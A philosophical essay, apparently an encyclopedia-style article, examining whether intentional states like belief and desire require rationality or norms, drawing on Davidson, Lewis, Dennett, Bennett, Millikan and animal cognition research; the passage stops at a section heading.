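# Intentionality Without Rationality or Norms: Can Thought and Goal-Directed Behaviour Be Defined Neutrally?

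## What does it mean to build rationality or correctness into intentional states?

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Philosophers call states with this property intentional states, such as a thought about a piano, a memory of last summer, a wish for rain, or a goal. They disagree about what a creature or machine needs in order to have such states. Many hold that only a largely rational system can have beliefs and desires. Many also hold that thought essentially involves norms, which are standards of what someone ought to think or do. Their opponents want to describe thought and goal-directed behaviour in causal, statistical or functional terms, and deny that such a description leaves out the thought.

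The modern discussion of intentionality goes back to Franz Brentano, who took the idea from medieval philosophy and put it at the centre of his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon has an object. For example, to judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* finds three theses in this passage. Mental states are about things other than themselves; their objects have a peculiar status, which Brentano called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and nothing else, have intentionality. Scholars still argue over whether "inexistence" meant existing inside the mind, possibly not existing at all, or both. The possibility of not existing is puzzling because, as Allen (2001) points out in *Intentionality*, nobody can ride a unicorn, since there are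 none, but people can want to ride one. Wanting, unlike riding, doesn't require its object to exist, and in 1911 Brentano wondered whether to call this a relation or merely something "quasi-relational".

Sentences in a book are about things, although the book has no mind. Tim Crane's *Intentionality* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual defence of the claim that only minds have intentionality, which is that the sentences get theirs from the people who write and read them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality and contrast it with the original intentionality of the writer's and reader's own states. The dispute over rationality and norms concerns the original kind.

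### Attitude, content and purpose

Ana wants milk. She believes that the shop on the corner is open, and she walks there. The shop is closed.

Philosophers distinguish the attitude in Ana's belief, which is believing, from its content, which is that the shop is open. She could take a different attitude to the same content, such as hoping or fearing that the shop is open, and she could believe other things. Contents can also differ even when they are about the same object. Suppose the shop is the oldest building in town, but Ana doesn't know this. She believes that the shop is open, but she does not believe that the oldest building in town is open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that she loves Superman but does not believe that she loves Clark Kent.

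Belief and desire also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's shopping list, from 1957. A shopper fills a bag from a list, while a detective follows and writes a second list of whatever goes into the bag. If the shopper's list doesn't match the bag, the shopper made a mistake in filling the bag. If the detective's list doesn't match, the detective made a mistake in writing the list. Ana's desire for milk is like the shopper's list, and her belief about the shop is like the detective's.

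The usual way of explaining this already contains normative words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the blame falls on the shopper, and that the detective "should correct his list". One can try to make the same point without such words by saying that when Ana sees the locked door, she drops the belief and keeps the desire. The wider dispute is about whether neutral descriptions like this one leave anything out.

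The word "intentional" misleads newcomers because in everyday English it means "on purpose", as when we call Ana's walk intentional. In philosophy, her belief is an intentional state because it is about the shop, even though believing it isn't something she did on purpose. An intention to act is just one kind of intentional state. The philosophical word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the picture behind it is of a mind aiming at its objects as an archer aims at a target.

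### A false belief, a missed duty and a walk that makes sense

We can make at least three claims about Ana, though an onlooker might say only that she "got it wrong". Her belief is false (correctness), she should have checked the opening hours (a norm), and her walk fits her belief and her desire (coherence).

Small changes to the story show that these are distinct. Suppose Ana did telephone and the shopkeeper told her he was open, but a burst pipe made him close before she left home. Her belief is false, but nobody can fault her for not checking. Or suppose she never checked and the shop happened to be open. Her belief is then true, but she can still be faulted for not checking. Or suppose she checked, the shop is open, and she wants milk and has no competing plans that morning, but she walks to the river and stands there. Her belief is correct and well supported, but her behaviour does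 not fit it.

A reader may object that Ana cannot really have wanted milk in the river case. This reaction lends plausibility to the rationality requirement, the claim that a system has intentional states only if it is largely rational. One odd walk is hardly enough to settle whether she wanted milk, but if everything she does is this odd, it becomes harder to say that she has desires.

For a belief, "correct" may mean no more than "true". The belief that the shop is open has a correctness condition, that the shop is open, which divides possible situations into those where the belief is true and those where it is false. Philosophers disagree about whether this condition also implies an "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reports that opponents of built-in norms say "correct" has both a normative and a non-normative use, while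 defenders reply that calling anything correct already applies a norm to it.

"She should have checked" is ambiguous too. It may be advice about means, that someone who wants milk should check the hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows Georg Henrik von Wright's example that anyone who wants to make a hut habitable ought to heat it. This kind of "ought" applies only while the person has the goal, so if Ana stops wanting milk, it no longer gives her a reason to check the hours. Philosophers who think that norms belong to the nature of thought mean an "ought" that applies to Ana simply because she has a belief, whatever she wants. They disagree about which "ought" it is. One candidate is that people ought to believe only what they have evidence for, and another is that they ought not to believe what is false. In the burst-pipe story, Ana satisfies the evidence norm but violates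 the truth norm.

Coherence is the easiest to define exactly. In decision theory, an act fits an agent's beliefs and desires if no available alternative has a higher expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns to them. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that the shop is open, and that getting milk has a value of 10 for her and the walk a value of −2. Walking then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, against 0 for staying at home. If she were only 10% confident, it would be 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the walk would no longer fit. The calculation does not depend on whether the shop is actually open or whether Ana formed her beliefs as she should have. It also does not express approval of the act, since it would apply in the same way to a burglar going to rob the till.

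This shows that the three claims differ in meaning, but not that Ana could have beliefs if no norms applied to her or if nothing she did cohered. Someone can call a figure a triangle without mentioning the sum of its angles, yet the angles of a flat triangle must add up to 180 degrees. Similarly, a defender of the rationality requirement, or of built-in norms, can accept every variation on the story and still hold that having beliefs requires rationality or norms.

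### Definition, determination, attribution

Rationality can enter a theory of intentional states as part of their definition, as part of what determines their content, or as part of a method for finding out what someone thinks. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) contains all three. Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from these what Karl believes, desires and means. He lists six principles that constrain the answer. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which are roughly those that "we" would have had, given Karl's evidence and training. Under the Rationalization Principle, these beliefs and desires should supply good reasons for Karl's bodily movements, ideally in the sense of expected utility.

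Lewis treats these principles as parts of a common-sense theory of persons that implicitly *defines* belief and desire. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it "more or less conforms" to the theory. On this view, Ana has a belief about the shop only if some assignment of beliefs and desires to her makes her behaviour, on the whole, sensible. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions such as the morning by the river. But such a definition settles some questions before anyone has investigated them. An animal or a computer program whose behaviour fits no such pattern has no beliefs, whatever goes on inside it. Allen thinks it is a mistake to fix a definition so early. He notes that chemists did not need a precise definition of gold before they compared specimens, and that defining it by colour and density would have prejudged what they were trying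 to learn.

*Determination* concerns what gives Ana's state its content, making it the belief that the shop is open rather than the belief that the bank is open, or no belief at all. Lewis asks, "how do the facts determine these facts?" The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave rational relations a large part in the answer. *The Normativity of Intentionality*, by Julie Yoo, quotes his example of someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu and should therefore believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure she has the second belief, we should hesitate to interpret any remark of hers as showing that she thinks Tahiti is west of Honolulu. Davidson's reason was that a belief's identity depends largely on its logical relations to other beliefs, so changing those relations would make it a different belief. On this view, if Ana's state had no tendency to combine with her desire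 for milk, or with the thought that open shops let people in, it would not be the belief that the shop is open.

Rationality or correctness can be part of the definition of an intentional state without determining which state someone is in, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* credit Allan Gibbard with the view that the *concept* of meaning is normative although the *property* of meaning is not. The property could also be normative although the concept is not, just as atomic structure makes a lump of metal gold, although people meant gold by "gold" for thousands of years without having heard of atoms. A theory can also combine rational and non-rational conditions. For example, it could require overall coherence before it counts anything as a belief, but let Ana's past causal contact with one particular shop determine which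 shop her belief is about.

*Attribution* is the everyday task of working out what people think. A neighbour sees Ana set off towards the shop with an empty bag and concludes that she wants something from it and believes it is open. He assumes that her walk makes sense, and he could not reach his conclusion without some such assumption. Lewis says explicitly that attribution is not his subject. He uses an all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of determination, and the limits of real interpreters are irrelevant to his purpose.

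Even if nobody can find out what Ana believes without assuming that she is rational, it doesn't follow that being rational is part of having beliefs. An assayer who tests gold by its density relies on a correlation, since density is not what makes the metal gold. The neighbour may likewise rely on the fact that people are mostly coherent, which could be due to how humans have evolved and grown up rather than to what a belief is. Suppose that this morning Ana is walking from sheer habit, with no thought of milk or opening hours, and the neighbour mistakenly ascribes a belief to her. If there is a fact that he has got wrong, and other evidence could in principle correct him, then he was using his assumption to find out her beliefs, which exist independently of it.

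Davidson did move from the method to the nature of the thing. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes him as inferring the normative character of belief from the constraints on a successful interpreter, and raises doubts about how much force such arguments have. The inference needs a further premise, roughly that there is nothing more to having a belief than what a fully informed interpreter would be right to ascribe. That premise is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system best interpreted as having them. Grant it, and a principle that every correct interpretation must respect becomes a condition on having beliefs. But it is a large claim about the nature of mind, and the success of ordinary mind-reading does not establish it. (In the other direction the inference is easier. If rationality were part of the definition of belief,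 interpreters would have every right to assume it.)

### Two questions and four positions

Rationality and norms tend to appear together in this literature. *The Normativity of Meaning* separates two ideas that share the slogan that meaning is normative. The first, from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein, is that if someone means *plus* by "+", that fact justifies the answer "125" when somebody asks for 68 + 57. The second is Davidson's claim that rationality constrains interpretation. Kripke's idea concerns justification, not how rational the speaker is overall, and a constraint of overall coherence need not involve an "ought".

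The first question is whether a system must be largely rational to have intentional states. The second is whether having such states, or states with content, essentially involves a norm. "Rational" has several senses, but here it can mean coherence among beliefs, desires and actions. "Essentially" covers more than one view of norms. Some philosophers hold that norms come first and give Ana's belief its content, while others hold only that an "ought" follows once her belief has its content. Assuming for practical purposes that Ana is rational settles neither question, since a neighbour who does so can still answer yes or no to each.

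| Position | Must Ana be largely rational to believe anything? | Does an "ought" come with her belief as such? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Rationality alone | Yes | No |
| Norms alone | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

On Yoo's reading, Davidson holds that a mind must be mostly rational and that the norms of rationality help to fix what its thoughts are. Yoo adds that people can still report a belief without evaluating it, and that most of the time they do so with complete neutrality. Davidson's position is hard to classify, though, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of his later remarks among the works that resist the idea that belief by its nature carries an "ought" to believe the truth.

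Someone who builds in rationality but not norms holds that any believer must show some coherence, just as any crystal must have some regular arrangement of atoms, without adding that the believer ought to be coherent. Lewis can be read this way, with some work. His Principle of Charity contains the word "ought", but his improved version says instead that some common method of reasoning must lead roughly from Karl's evidence to Karl's beliefs and from our evidence to ours, which describes a similarity between people. A critic will reply that there is still a norm in the choice of "our" reasoning as the standard.

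Ruth Millikan describes norms that do not depend on rationality. She starts from the observation that a heart ought to pump blood even when it fails to, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Hearts are neither rational nor about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan claims that representing requires a biological function, since a device can misrepresent only if it was supposed to do something. A very simple animal could meet this condition without a coherent system of beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about whether "supposed to" expresses a real norm here or only a fact about evolutionary history.

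Those who accept neither usually appeal to causes. Smoke means fire because fires produce smoke, and on this approach a mental state is about shops because it has a more elaborate law-like connection with shops. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske developed theories of this kind, and both rejected the step from a correctness condition to an "ought". These theories must explain how Ana, standing in front of a locked shop, can believe it is open, since smoke cannot be mistaken about fire in this way. Crane reports in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that causal theories have had great difficulty accounting for such misrepresentation.

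## Should the capacity for meaningful behaviour be called reason, rationality or neither?

The claim that only rational creatures have beliefs may be bold or nearly trivial, depending on whether "rational" is contrasted with "irrational" or "non-rational". Millar (2001), in *Rationality and Higher-Order Intentionality*, notes that when we call human beings rational animals, we mean the contrast with "non-rational". In this sense the word names a capacity, which rivers and stones lack. When contrasted with "irrational", it evaluates how well someone thinks or acts. Millar calls this evaluative rationality and suggests that it requires people to avoid inconsistent beliefs, to adopt a new belief only if what they know entails it or is evidence for it, and not to have a goal while doing nothing that is necessary for reaching it.

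When Ana wants milk but goes to stand by the river, she breaks the requirement about goals. The river has no goals or beliefs, so it breaks no requirement. Only something with the capacity for meaningful behaviour can be irrational, so Ana is irrational in this case but not non-rational.

"Reason" usually refers to the capacity. According to the reference article *Rationality*, a traditional theory of the mind treats reason as a faculty that humans have and other animals lack, whereas rationality in the ordinary sense is reasonableness, which means having justified beliefs and sensible goals and making judicious decisions. People can have the faculty of reason and use it badly.

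### Bennett's bees and Newell's agents

In *Rationality* (1964), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett defines rationality as whatever marks humans off, in intellectual capacity, "sharply and importantly from all other known species". This leaves open what the capacity is. To find out, Bennett started with honeybees, which plainly lack it, and imagined changing them until they had it.

In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how Bennett adds abilities to imaginary bees until he considers them rational. A real scout bee performs a waggle dance that informs other bees where food is. Bennett grants that rules cover the dance, since it varies regularly with the location of the food, but he denies that bees *have* rules, because a creature that has a rule must be able to break it. So he imagines bees that react in a special way to a dance they know breaks the rules,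 and he calls this reaction denial. He adds dances about the past, the future and danger, built from parts that the bees can recombine. One irresponsible bee could then wipe out the hive's whole stock of reasons by denying everything, so Bennett adds a further kind of denial, for occasions when a bee "knows" that another has given a bad reason. These bees can act appropriately to what is past or universally true, as well as to what is present, and Bennett locates rationality in this ability.

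If "rationality" means this, then "no beliefs without rationality" has the startling implication that no animals except humans have beliefs. Dennett calls the idea that animals have no beliefs an oversimplified dogma that our high opinion of language encourages.

The word "rationality" covers far more in artificial intelligence. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that we can describe some systems purely as agents with knowledge, goals and possible actions. His "principle of rationality" is that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. The action doesn't have to be the best available. If two actions would each reach the goal, the principle selects both, and further principles have to narrow the choice. Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent that lets the observer compute its behaviour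 from the principle. He added in a footnote that he was not trying to address everything philosophers mean by rationality, such as being able to give reasons for what one does.

On these definitions, only something rational can have knowledge, and no discovery could show otherwise, because Newell used the principle to define knowledge. He also did not blame agents for failing to follow it. If Ana knows the way to the shop, wants milk and goes to the river, the prediction based on the principle is wrong, and Newell would look for an explanation one level down, in the symbols and processes that produce her behaviour. He expected many such failures. One of his examples is the princess in a Frank Stockton short story, who can direct her lover to a door with a tiger behind it or to one with a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry. Even if we knew everything she knows, we could not work out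 which door she chose. Renaming Newell's principle the "knowledge-to-action law" would take nothing away from the theory.

Other stipulative definitions are more harmful. Some theorists define rationality as maximising utility. The article *Rationality* objects that this evades a normative question, because it settles by definition whether rational people must maximise utility, which should be open to argument.

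### Starlings, addicts and digestive systems

In 2006, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three kinds of rationality that animal researchers had been conflating. Behaviour is economically rational if it maximises some expected utility, and biologically rational if it promotes fitness, roughly survival and reproduction. In the third sense, the one philosophers and psychologists usually mean, rationality depends on whether reasoning produced the belief or action.

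Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, illustrate economic rationality with starlings, which roughly maximise their net energy gain by walking to food that is very close and flying to food that is farther away. But this standard is easy to meet. We could apply it to a digestive system, and an addict who takes as much of his drug as he can get would meet it well. Biological rationality excludes the addict but includes any plant whose lineage has flourished.

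An animal can also be rational in one of these ways and not the other. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) comments on work by Kacelnik and his colleagues showing that satisfying the economists' axioms of consistent choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. An animal may, for example, sensibly experiment with an option that yields less energy in the short term. Calling an animal "rational" therefore conveys very little unless we say in which sense.

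Melis and Monsó think that, on all notions of rationality, to call a belief or action rational is to say that it meets some normative standard. They explain this as saying that we can assess whether it conforms to a norm. But a belief or action can be open to assessment and still fall short of the standard, just as a teacher can mark an exam that the student has failed. Meeting the standard is rationality in Millar's evaluative sense, while being open to assessment is much closer to the capacity that makes irrationality possible.

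### Does the lion have a reason to crouch?

"Having a reason" is ambiguous in a similar way. Dennett separates doing things for reasons from having reasons for doing them. Some gazelles leap high into the air when a predator chases them. The reason is that the leap shows they are too fit to be worth chasing, and a weak gazelle could not fake it. Neither the gazelle nor the predator needs to know this. Natural selection favoured the leap because of this effect, and in this sense even trees and bacteria do things for reasons.

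Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that some animals have reasons in a stronger sense, in which the reasons are the animal's own. She contrasts conditioned behaviour with intentional action. An animal that has learned by classical conditioning to associate a place with food will keep approaching that place, even if an experimenter withholds the food whenever it approaches. The behaviour is not completely rigid, since rats approach less once they associate the food with nausea. An intentional agent, by contrast, can separate means from ends. If one way of getting the food fails, it can try another, and the same goal leads it to act differently when it perceives different things.

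This flexibility falls well short of human conceptual thought, which lets us use information from one setting in any inference we like. An animal might work out who outranks whom in its group but be unable to make the same kind of inference about anything else. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

Hurley also accuses some of her opponents of equivocating. They argue that an agent with its own perspective must have reasons, and that having reasons requires concepts and general inference, so such an agent must have both. Hurley accepts the first step if "having reasons" means only that actions make sense from the agent's point of view, but the second step needs a richer meaning. However, she thinks intentional agency essentially involves norms, relative to which an agent can make mistakes, so she isn't asking for a neutral vocabulary.

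In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent traces a related disagreement to Aristotle and Kant. Suppose a hunting lion perceives that a buffalo is upwind and crouches in the high grass. On the Aristotelian account, she has a reason to crouch because crouching would help her reach her goal in the situation as she perceives it. On the Kantian account, acting for a reason means acting because one acknowledges a principle or rule, and nothing suggests that the lion does this.

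Both traditions, as Okrent presents them, accept that intentional states are those that play an essential role in rational explanations of action, and that this role fixes their content. The Kantian then argues that rational explanations apply only to agents who are moved by norms they acknowledge. To acknowledge a norm, an agent must be able to make it explicit to itself, which requires language. On this view, the lion has no language, so no rational explanation applies to her and she has no real intentional states. When we say that she wants the buffalo, the intentionality is only derived from ours. Okrent reconstructs this argument from the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, and finds essentially the same one in Wilfrid Sellars and Davidson.

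Brandom also remarks that actions "just are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons", and that offering a reason is making an assertion. Okrent replies that this alone does not exclude animals. His dog drops a chewy toy at his feet and nuzzles him until he throws it. It is appropriate to explain this by saying that the dog wants to play, even if the dog never offers that explanation and nobody else is around to offer it. To exclude animals, the Kantian needs the further premise that the agent must acknowledge a norm.

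That premise uses "rational explanation" ambiguously. If the phrase means explanation by goals and perceptions, the lion's states figure in such explanations and can get their content from them. If it means explanation by acknowledged norms, the lion's states do not figure in them, but then an Aristotelian has no reason to accept that only rational explanations fix content. The Kantian would have to show this separately. Okrent argues that Kantian reasons depend on Aristotelian ones, because only something that can act for a goal could act from a rule, while some animals act for goals but cannot follow rules.

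### The slide from capacity to good reasoning

In his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson counts an animal as rational if it has beliefs, desires and similar attitudes at all, however confused or unjustified they are. If we use the word only in this way, then "no belief without rationality" is true by definition. It is also uninformative about how well any believer reasons, since all we have done is give the believers another name. Readers easily take it to be informative, by an argument like this:

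1. Anything with beliefs, desires or goals is rational.
2. Anything rational mostly avoids inconsistency, mostly believes what its evidence supports and mostly takes the means to its ends.
3. Therefore, anything with beliefs, desires or goals mostly does these things.

The first premise is true by definition if "rational" means having the capacity. The second is plausible if "rational" is an evaluation, the opposite of "irrational". The conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises, and then one of them becomes a substantial claim that needs its own defence. The same ambiguity in "moral" can lead to the false conclusion that there are no murders: only moral beings can commit murder, since a falling rock is not a murderer, and moral beings do not commit murder.

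Hardly anyone would publish the argument in this form. The change of meaning is more likely to happen between a definition and its later use, or between a writer and a reader. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of animal cognition, defines being rational as reasoning based on logic. He notes that this is neutral about physical mechanism, so that both organisms and computing machines can qualify. He then adds that one can also consider rational behaviour to be optimal or ideal. Both uses are legitimate, but a hurried reader could conclude that a machine whose behaviour follows logic is behaving ideally. (It might be reasoning flawlessly from false premises towards a goal that will destroy it.)

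The word "rational" also carries praise, which makes it hard to use purely as a label. Dennett has elsewhere called it a general-purpose term of cognitive approval. In his review of Bennett, he writes that the emotional and social implications of talk about rationality are hard to keep in check, and that it is best to remove them at the start and bring them back only when they are needed. Bennett managed much of this while keeping the word, by starting with bees, including an invented species, because people have less to be vain about in bees. So changing the name isn't the only way to keep approval out of the description, although it is easier than Bennett's approach.

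Suppose a program pursues a goal persistently, changes its methods when they fail, and stores many contradictory statements that it never reconciles. In Davidson's sense, the program is rational if its states amount to beliefs and desires, but it is not rational in the sense of being consistent. Two people could therefore agree about everything the program does and still argue over whether to call it rational. They could avoid this dispute with a neutral term such as "intentional dynamics", meaning how states directed at things or goals arise, interact, change and produce behaviour. They could then agree that the program's dynamics are goal-directed and partly incoherent, and turn to the substantive question of how much incoherence is compatible with having beliefs.

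The argument's conclusion could still be true despite the equivocation. Davidson and Lewis both have reasons for tying beliefs to a largely coherent pattern that do not depend on it. A neutral name makes the need for such a reason clear, because "whatever has beliefs and goals is rational" may sound true by definition, but "whatever has beliefs and goals keeps most of its beliefs consistent" does not.

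### What a neutral word might hide

Defenders of the older vocabulary can reply that "reason" names a real kind, and that a word covering starlings, lions and people will hide it. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* gives this reply some support. It distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. If you run for the last bus and miss it by a wide margin, you may have been trying to reach it before it left, or hoping that the driver would see you and wait. You may have been aware of neither reason, although the running had a purpose and there were good reasons for it. At other times you are aware of a reason as a reason, and that awareness is part of what makes you act. In Butterfill's view, infants, dogs and rats act purposively but show no sign of reflecting on reasons.

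Butterfill argues that the two kinds of action need different explanations. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason might be that she likes lilies, or that she appreciates any flowers. Philosophers he calls Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind, such as the belief he acted on, determines which reason it was. Those he calls Teleologists say that the function of the action determines it. On Millikan's version, we should ask why purchases like this one succeeded in the past. Philosophers usually treat these as rival theories of one thing, but Butterfill thinks each fits a different kind of action. He argues that if there were only one kind, our concern with reasons would make no difference to what we do.

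Melis and Monsó draw a similar distinction for beliefs. A thirsty gazelle scans a waterhole, detects no predators and believes it is safe to drink. When the bushes rustle, she changes her mind and runs. She responds to evidence, but she doesn't have to think of it *as* evidence. Responding to an undermining defeater is harder. Suppose Ana believes a shop is open because a voice on the telephone said so, and then learns that the voice was an old recording. This removes her reason for thinking the shop is open without showing that it is closed. Melis and Monsó argue that responding to such a discovery would be a key sign of reflective reasoning, and that some experiments suggest certain animals can do it. If they are right, reflective reasoning is a real kind found in more than one species.

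A difference of this sort supports having a special name for the ability to consider reasons as reasons, but not applying that name to everything with beliefs and goals. On Melis and Monsó's account, the gazelle at the waterhole has both beliefs and goals, whether or not she can reflect. We could keep "reason" for the narrower ability, much as Bennett kept "rationality" for his, but we would still need another word for what she shares with us.

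A stronger reply denies that she shares it. Sellars held that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and John McDowell and Brandom have both developed the idea. Melis and Monsó report that many contemporary philosophers either reserve rationality for humans or think that human rationality is inherently different from what is called rationality in animals. One could go further and say that Ana's wanting milk is a different kind of thing from a lion's wanting meat, rather than the same kind of thing with reflection added. A neutral word for both would then be like "bat", which names both a flying mammal and a piece of cricket equipment. But this claim needs an argument, because Ana and the lion resemble each other. Both adjust what they do to what they perceive, and both try something else when a method fails. A neutral description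 can record these resemblances without assuming that Ana's behaviour and the lion's have the same underlying explanation.

A neutral word might also hide what makes all these cases a group. Ana could telephone for a delivery, walk to the shop or borrow from a neighbour. These movements have little physically in common, but they belong together because each would get her milk, given what she believes. In a 1983 reply to Dennett about the vervet monkey's leopard alarm, Bennett wrote that if only a narrow range of physical stimuli sets off the alarm, a mechanical generalisation covers the facts and we should drop the talk of leopards and goals. Such talk is justified when it captures a class of events that no single mechanical generalisation covers. This is a good reason to keep describing animals in terms of goals. However, Bennett's own generalisation for the monkey is that whenever it registers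 a situation as a leopard threat, it does something that avoids leopards. That doesn't require calling the monkey rational, and by Bennett's 1964 definition the monkey isn't.

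## Why have philosophers held that there is no thought without rationality?

A neutral name leaves open how coherent a believer has to be. Davidson, Dennett and Lewis each argued that a creature whose states did not largely fit together would have no beliefs or desires. All three start from the observation, which is hard to deny, that we understand other people by assuming that they are rational. Each then needs a different additional premise to reach a claim about what beliefs are.

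### Davidson's interpreter

A traveller hears a woman say "tilo" whenever the shutters of a shop go up. He could guess what the word means if he knew she believed the shop was open, and he could work out what she believes if he knew what the word means, but he knows neither. Davidson, whose teacher W. V. Quine had posed a similar problem about translation, proposed that the interpreter start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in plain view. The interpreter can then use the beliefs he has provisionally attributed to her to work out what her words mean, and adjust both the beliefs and the meanings until they fit everything she says.

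This assumption is called the principle of charity. The interpreter tries to find the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards, in a phrase of Davidson's that Lewis quotes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, charity makes interpretation possible by ruling out that the person is predominantly irrational, although several interpretations may still fit all her behaviour.

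Davidson's argument for the rationality requirement runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is the belief it is largely because of its logical relations to the person's other beliefs and desires.
2. So an interpreter can ascribe a belief to someone only by finding a largely coherent pattern of beliefs and desires that it belongs to.
3. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than what a fully informed interpreter would be right to ascribe.
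4. Therefore, only a largely coherent creature has beliefs and desires.

The first premise is plausible, but it supports less coherence than the conclusion requires. If Ana believes that the shop is open, she presumably has to be ready to draw a few conclusions, such as that she could go in and buy something. It doesn't follow that the belief must fit with her views on taxation or the afterlife. Her mind could consist of many clusters of beliefs, each coherent internally but at odds with the others. Davidson could answer that the connections spread, since nobody can have beliefs about shops without having some about doors, money and other people. That may be right, but a highly connected web of beliefs can still contain many contradictions.

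The phrase "logical relations" is also ambiguous. It might mean the inferences that Ana actually makes or the ones she would make if she reasoned well. If her actual inferences fix what she believes, then changing them changes the belief, but they don't have to be good inferences. To show that thought requires rationality, Davidson needs the inferences that fix content to be largely correct.

His reason, in a passage that *The Normativity of Intentionality* quotes, is that we can identify the thoughts we study only by finding them rational by our own standards, whereas physicists don't have to find quarks rational. To say what Ana thinks, we have to use one of our own sentences, which we take to follow from some sentences and to imply others. If nothing in Ana's mind corresponded to those connections, "she believes that the shop is open" would be a misleading report.

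This is a good reason to expect that we could not *say* what a thoroughly incoherent creature believed. The third premise takes us from there to the conclusion that it believes nothing. Suppose a drug slowly disrupts the connections among Ana's beliefs until, by evening, nobody could interpret her, however much they knew about her. Davidson has to say that she then has no beliefs. An opponent can say that she still has some of them but can no longer use them, just as a library still contains its books after someone has burned the catalogue. Both views are consistent with the observation that interpreters need coherence.

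One motive for the third premise is that language is public. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, philosophers in this tradition hold that we must study what people mean and believe from the standpoint of others trying to understand them. This is somewhat plausible for the meanings of words, because children learn words from what others say and do, but it is less plausible for beliefs in general, unless one already thinks that beliefs depend on language.

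McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not even arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson accepted that most of anyone's beliefs must be true and offered this as an answer to the sceptic. McGinn's objection, however, applies to the part of charity that attributes true beliefs to the speaker. Someone deceived about everything around her might still be perfectly consistent, so a philosopher could give up the guarantee of truth and keep the requirement of coherence.

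### Charity and humanity

In "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as a rival to the principle of charity. An interpreter who follows it prefers the interpretation that makes the relations among the speaker's beliefs, desires and the world as similar as possible to the interpreter's own.

The two principles can lead to different interpretations. Suppose Ana sees a sign saying "Open" on a shop door and says that the shop is open, but the owner forgot to turn the sign round last night. Under a crude principle of charity, which maximises the number of true beliefs, we would take Ana to use "open" to mean "has a sign saying 'Open'". Under the principle of humanity, we would reach the obvious view that she means what we mean and has made a mistake, because we would have made it too. Lewis's improved Principle of Charity is close to the principle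 of humanity, since it allows for understandable errors like Ana's. Lewis also allows that Karl's training may have affected how he reasons, such as whether he is wary of hasty generalisation, as well as what he wants, such as whether he likes raw eel.

Grandy's principle of humanity also changes what an interpreter has to assume. If people regularly commit a certain fallacy, the interpreter should expect the speaker to commit it too, and can use this expectation to work out what she believes. So interpretation is possible because the interpreter knows a pattern connecting evidence, beliefs, desires and behaviour. Human patterns happen to be fairly rational, but an interpreter could also know a pattern that isn't.

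The principle of humanity would be parochial, however, as a condition on *having* beliefs. Creatures that reasoned much better than we do would resemble us less, but it would be odd to call them poorer candidates for having beliefs for that reason. The principle seems to be a good way to work out what others believe, but not a good way to define having beliefs, and the same might be true of the principle of charity.

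### Fitting a pattern and obeying an "ought"

Davidson wrote of an "irreducibly normative element" in all attributions of attitudes, and most philosophers regard his theory as normative. Timothy Schroeder thinks this reading is somewhat confused. In *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, he distinguishes a norm's categorisation scheme, which sorts things into those that conform and those that do not, from its force-maker, which gives the norm its authority.

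Suppose, for example, that a fairground forbids anyone under 1.2 metres tall to ride the roller coaster. The rule sorts people by height, and its authority comes from the owner's right to decide who rides. A doctor studying growth could sort her patients at the same height. She would be using the fairground's categories without forbidding anyone to do anything.

On Schroeder's view, Davidson uses the norms of rationality as the doctor uses the height limit, to sort creatures into those with minds, whose states largely fit the rational pattern, and those without. This sorting does not require that anyone *ought* to fit the pattern. Schroeder claims only that Davidson's own theory is not truly normative, and he sketches how one might formulate a Davidsonian theory that is.

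Yoo, by contrast, holds that mental states bear normative relations to one another because the norms of rationality help to determine their contents. She contrasts this with "light ought to bend in a black hole", which has no normative implications. But a standard can help to determine what something is without having authority over it. If Schroeder is right, someone can accept Davidson's whole argument, including its rationality requirement, and still consistently deny that thought essentially involves an "ought".

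### Dennett's chess computer

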